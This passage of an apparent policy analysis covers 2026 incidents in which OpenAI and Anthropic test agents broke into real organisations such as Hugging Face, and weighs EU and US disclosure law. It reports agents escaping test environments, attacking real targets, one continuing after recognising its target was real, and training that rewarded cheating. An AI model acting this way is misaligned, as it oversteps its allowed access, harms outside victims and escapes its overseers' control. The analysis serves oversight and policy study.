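| 27 July | Anthropic contacts the three victims and reaches two | Direct contact | No known duty |
| By 30 July | The Commission learns of Anthropic's incidents | Private notice | Disputed |
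| 30 July | The public and other developers learn of them | Anthropic's website | Voluntary |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company credits its own security team, but Reuters' sources said OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face's post, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI dates its own alert to 19 July, three days after the post.

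Neither developer mentioned the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel or a notice to a US federal agency in its announcements. There is no public record of a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office keeps such reports confidential. California said the Hugging Face breach fell below its reporting threshold.

### The European response

A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Act's reporting duty had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone until 2 August. The dates don't show whether the companies acted out of legal caution, goodwill or concern about the coming fines.

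The Commission then asked for more information in several rounds:

- In late August it sent its first formal requests about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that they covered how developers prevented people or AI from stealing models, how much access outside evaluators got, and how developers monitored models after release. She didn't name the companies that received them.
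- In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the rules. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.
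- In November it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

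The November questions are telling. Four months after two unusually detailed public disclosures, officials still had to ask how many incidents there had been.

Part of the reason is that outsiders had found more of them. In September researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it but wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, instead lists the wiki among the incidents OpenAI hadn't reported.

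In another case covered by the same article, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

### Did the AI Act cover the tests?

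The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The companies could argue that this exempts both sets of incidents, since they happened during internal tests. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* adds that the reporting duty covers only developers of models already on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release.

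Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. Scannell thinks the lawmakers never imagined this problem.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. One of its officials told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

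Two details help the Commission. The exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the tests arguably became that once the agents reached real companies. The exemption also covers work done before release, so it is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that played a smaller part in the Hugging Face breach.

Even if the Act applies, an event has to be reported only if it is a "serious incident". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It is hard to say whether the wiki takeover qualifies, because nobody has demonstrated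 measurable harm from it.

The Commission's interpretation is the more sensible policy, since a break-in harms its victims whether or not the model was on sale. But officials would still have to wait for an escape that happens to affect Europe. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case doesn't give companies legal certainty. Lagodinsky thinks the law will need updating if the exemption turns out to cover such escapes.

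### What American law required

No single US federal law is aimed at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and no general rule makes them disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. That is the conclusion of a Reuters explainer by Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* The laws that could apply were mostly written for other problems:

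| Rule | What triggers it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Securities rules | A public company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | The public, within four business days |
| Data-breach laws in all 50 states | Certain personal information is exposed | The people affected, and in some cases regulators |
| Federal laws for industries such as health and finance | Personal information is compromised | The people affected or regulators |
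| State AI laws, such as SB 53 | A narrowly defined "critical safety incident" | State officials |

A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell the public if none of these triggers applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misleads consumers about safety, but only after it has reason to suspect a problem. The FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, nearly three months after OpenAI's announcement, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

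The state AI laws come closest to covering the Hugging Face breach, but they probably don't cover it. Because nobody was injured, only the rule on models that deceive their developers could apply, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply. But the agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and the rule requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove for a break-in with limited damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often need a report to find out whether the definition applies. Even when it does, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

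### Would a model's properties have warned anyone?

OpenAI said the internal model that drove the Hugging Face breach was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, so an official who saw its parameter count or training compute would not have found either figure unusual. The public wouldn't have seen these figures, because a label on released models doesn't cover internal ones.

The safeguards around the model mattered much more. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure. Adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could cut its tendency to attack more than a hundredfold. The model had the same parameters with and without these additions, so a parameter count could not have distinguished the dangerous set-up from the safer one.

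A training-data summary would have done no better. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded some complex forms of cheating, which a list of websites and datasets wouldn't reveal. At Anthropic the immediate cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, over whether the test machines could reach the internet, which a description of the model wouldn't cover.

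Anthropic's incidents also involved three models. The oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a more advanced model will behave worse in a given test.

Compute figures could have helped indirectly, if a notice of a large training run had led officials to ask how the developer would contain the model during tests. But the warning would have come from the developer's answers, and none of the Commission's reported questions about the incidents concerned a model's size or training compute. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, however, calls for the ability to verify developers' claims about compute as well as test results.

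### How one disclosure led to another

Anthropic began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Anyone was unlikely to find such rare cases by chance. Anthropic needed a reason to search and a description of what to look for, which OpenAI's announcement provided.

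This is the best evidence so far that risk information from one developer can change what another does. But the information came from a public web page, so this doesn't show that the Forum's private exchange works. OpenAI's disclosure was also not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the police, so OpenAI would have run a serious risk of exposure if it had stayed silent.

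Disclosure also changed how the companies test. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, isolated its test environments more strictly, and required monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Anthropic promised to monitor its test records more and check outside testing companies more closely. It also encouraged other laboratories to review their own tests, but it is much harder to tell how many did.

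Two cases can't establish how often this happens. If a developer found similar break-ins and kept quiet, there would be no case to study. Both companies have large security teams and were testing hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, so a smaller firm, or one that discovered a biological danger, might behave differently. The incidents also can't show whether disclosing model properties serves other purposes, such as copyright. Much of the record comes from the companies, although the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's models behaved.

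### What a duty to report near misses would have added

The best opportunity to prevent the Hugging Face breach came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed the forbidden internet access. If a law had required a report within 15 days, officials would have had one by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Counting from 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident, a five-day deadline would have produced a report by 10 July, one day before the breach, and a 15-day deadline would have been too late.

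A report in June might also have helped Anthropic, if officials had passed on the warning. Anthropic could then have checked its own test machines a month earlier, though that would still have been too late to prevent the April break-in.

This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the near miss. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant the other team's observations in May were. A legal duty might have helped, because somebody would have had to collect those kinds of observations and decide whether to report them. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise concerns and who can stop a test.

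A reporting duty alone would have achieved nothing at Anthropic, because nobody there knew about the break-ins. The law would also have had to require developers to search their test records. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review could have caught the problem sooner.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice and give details later. Their proposal would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments.

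Such a law would still depend on the developer's judgement. OpenAI considers its agents' use of RubyGems harmless, so it might not have reported that case under a broader rule either. Outside researchers revealed both the RubyGems and wiki cases, which is a good reason to let them report incidents directly to the authorities.
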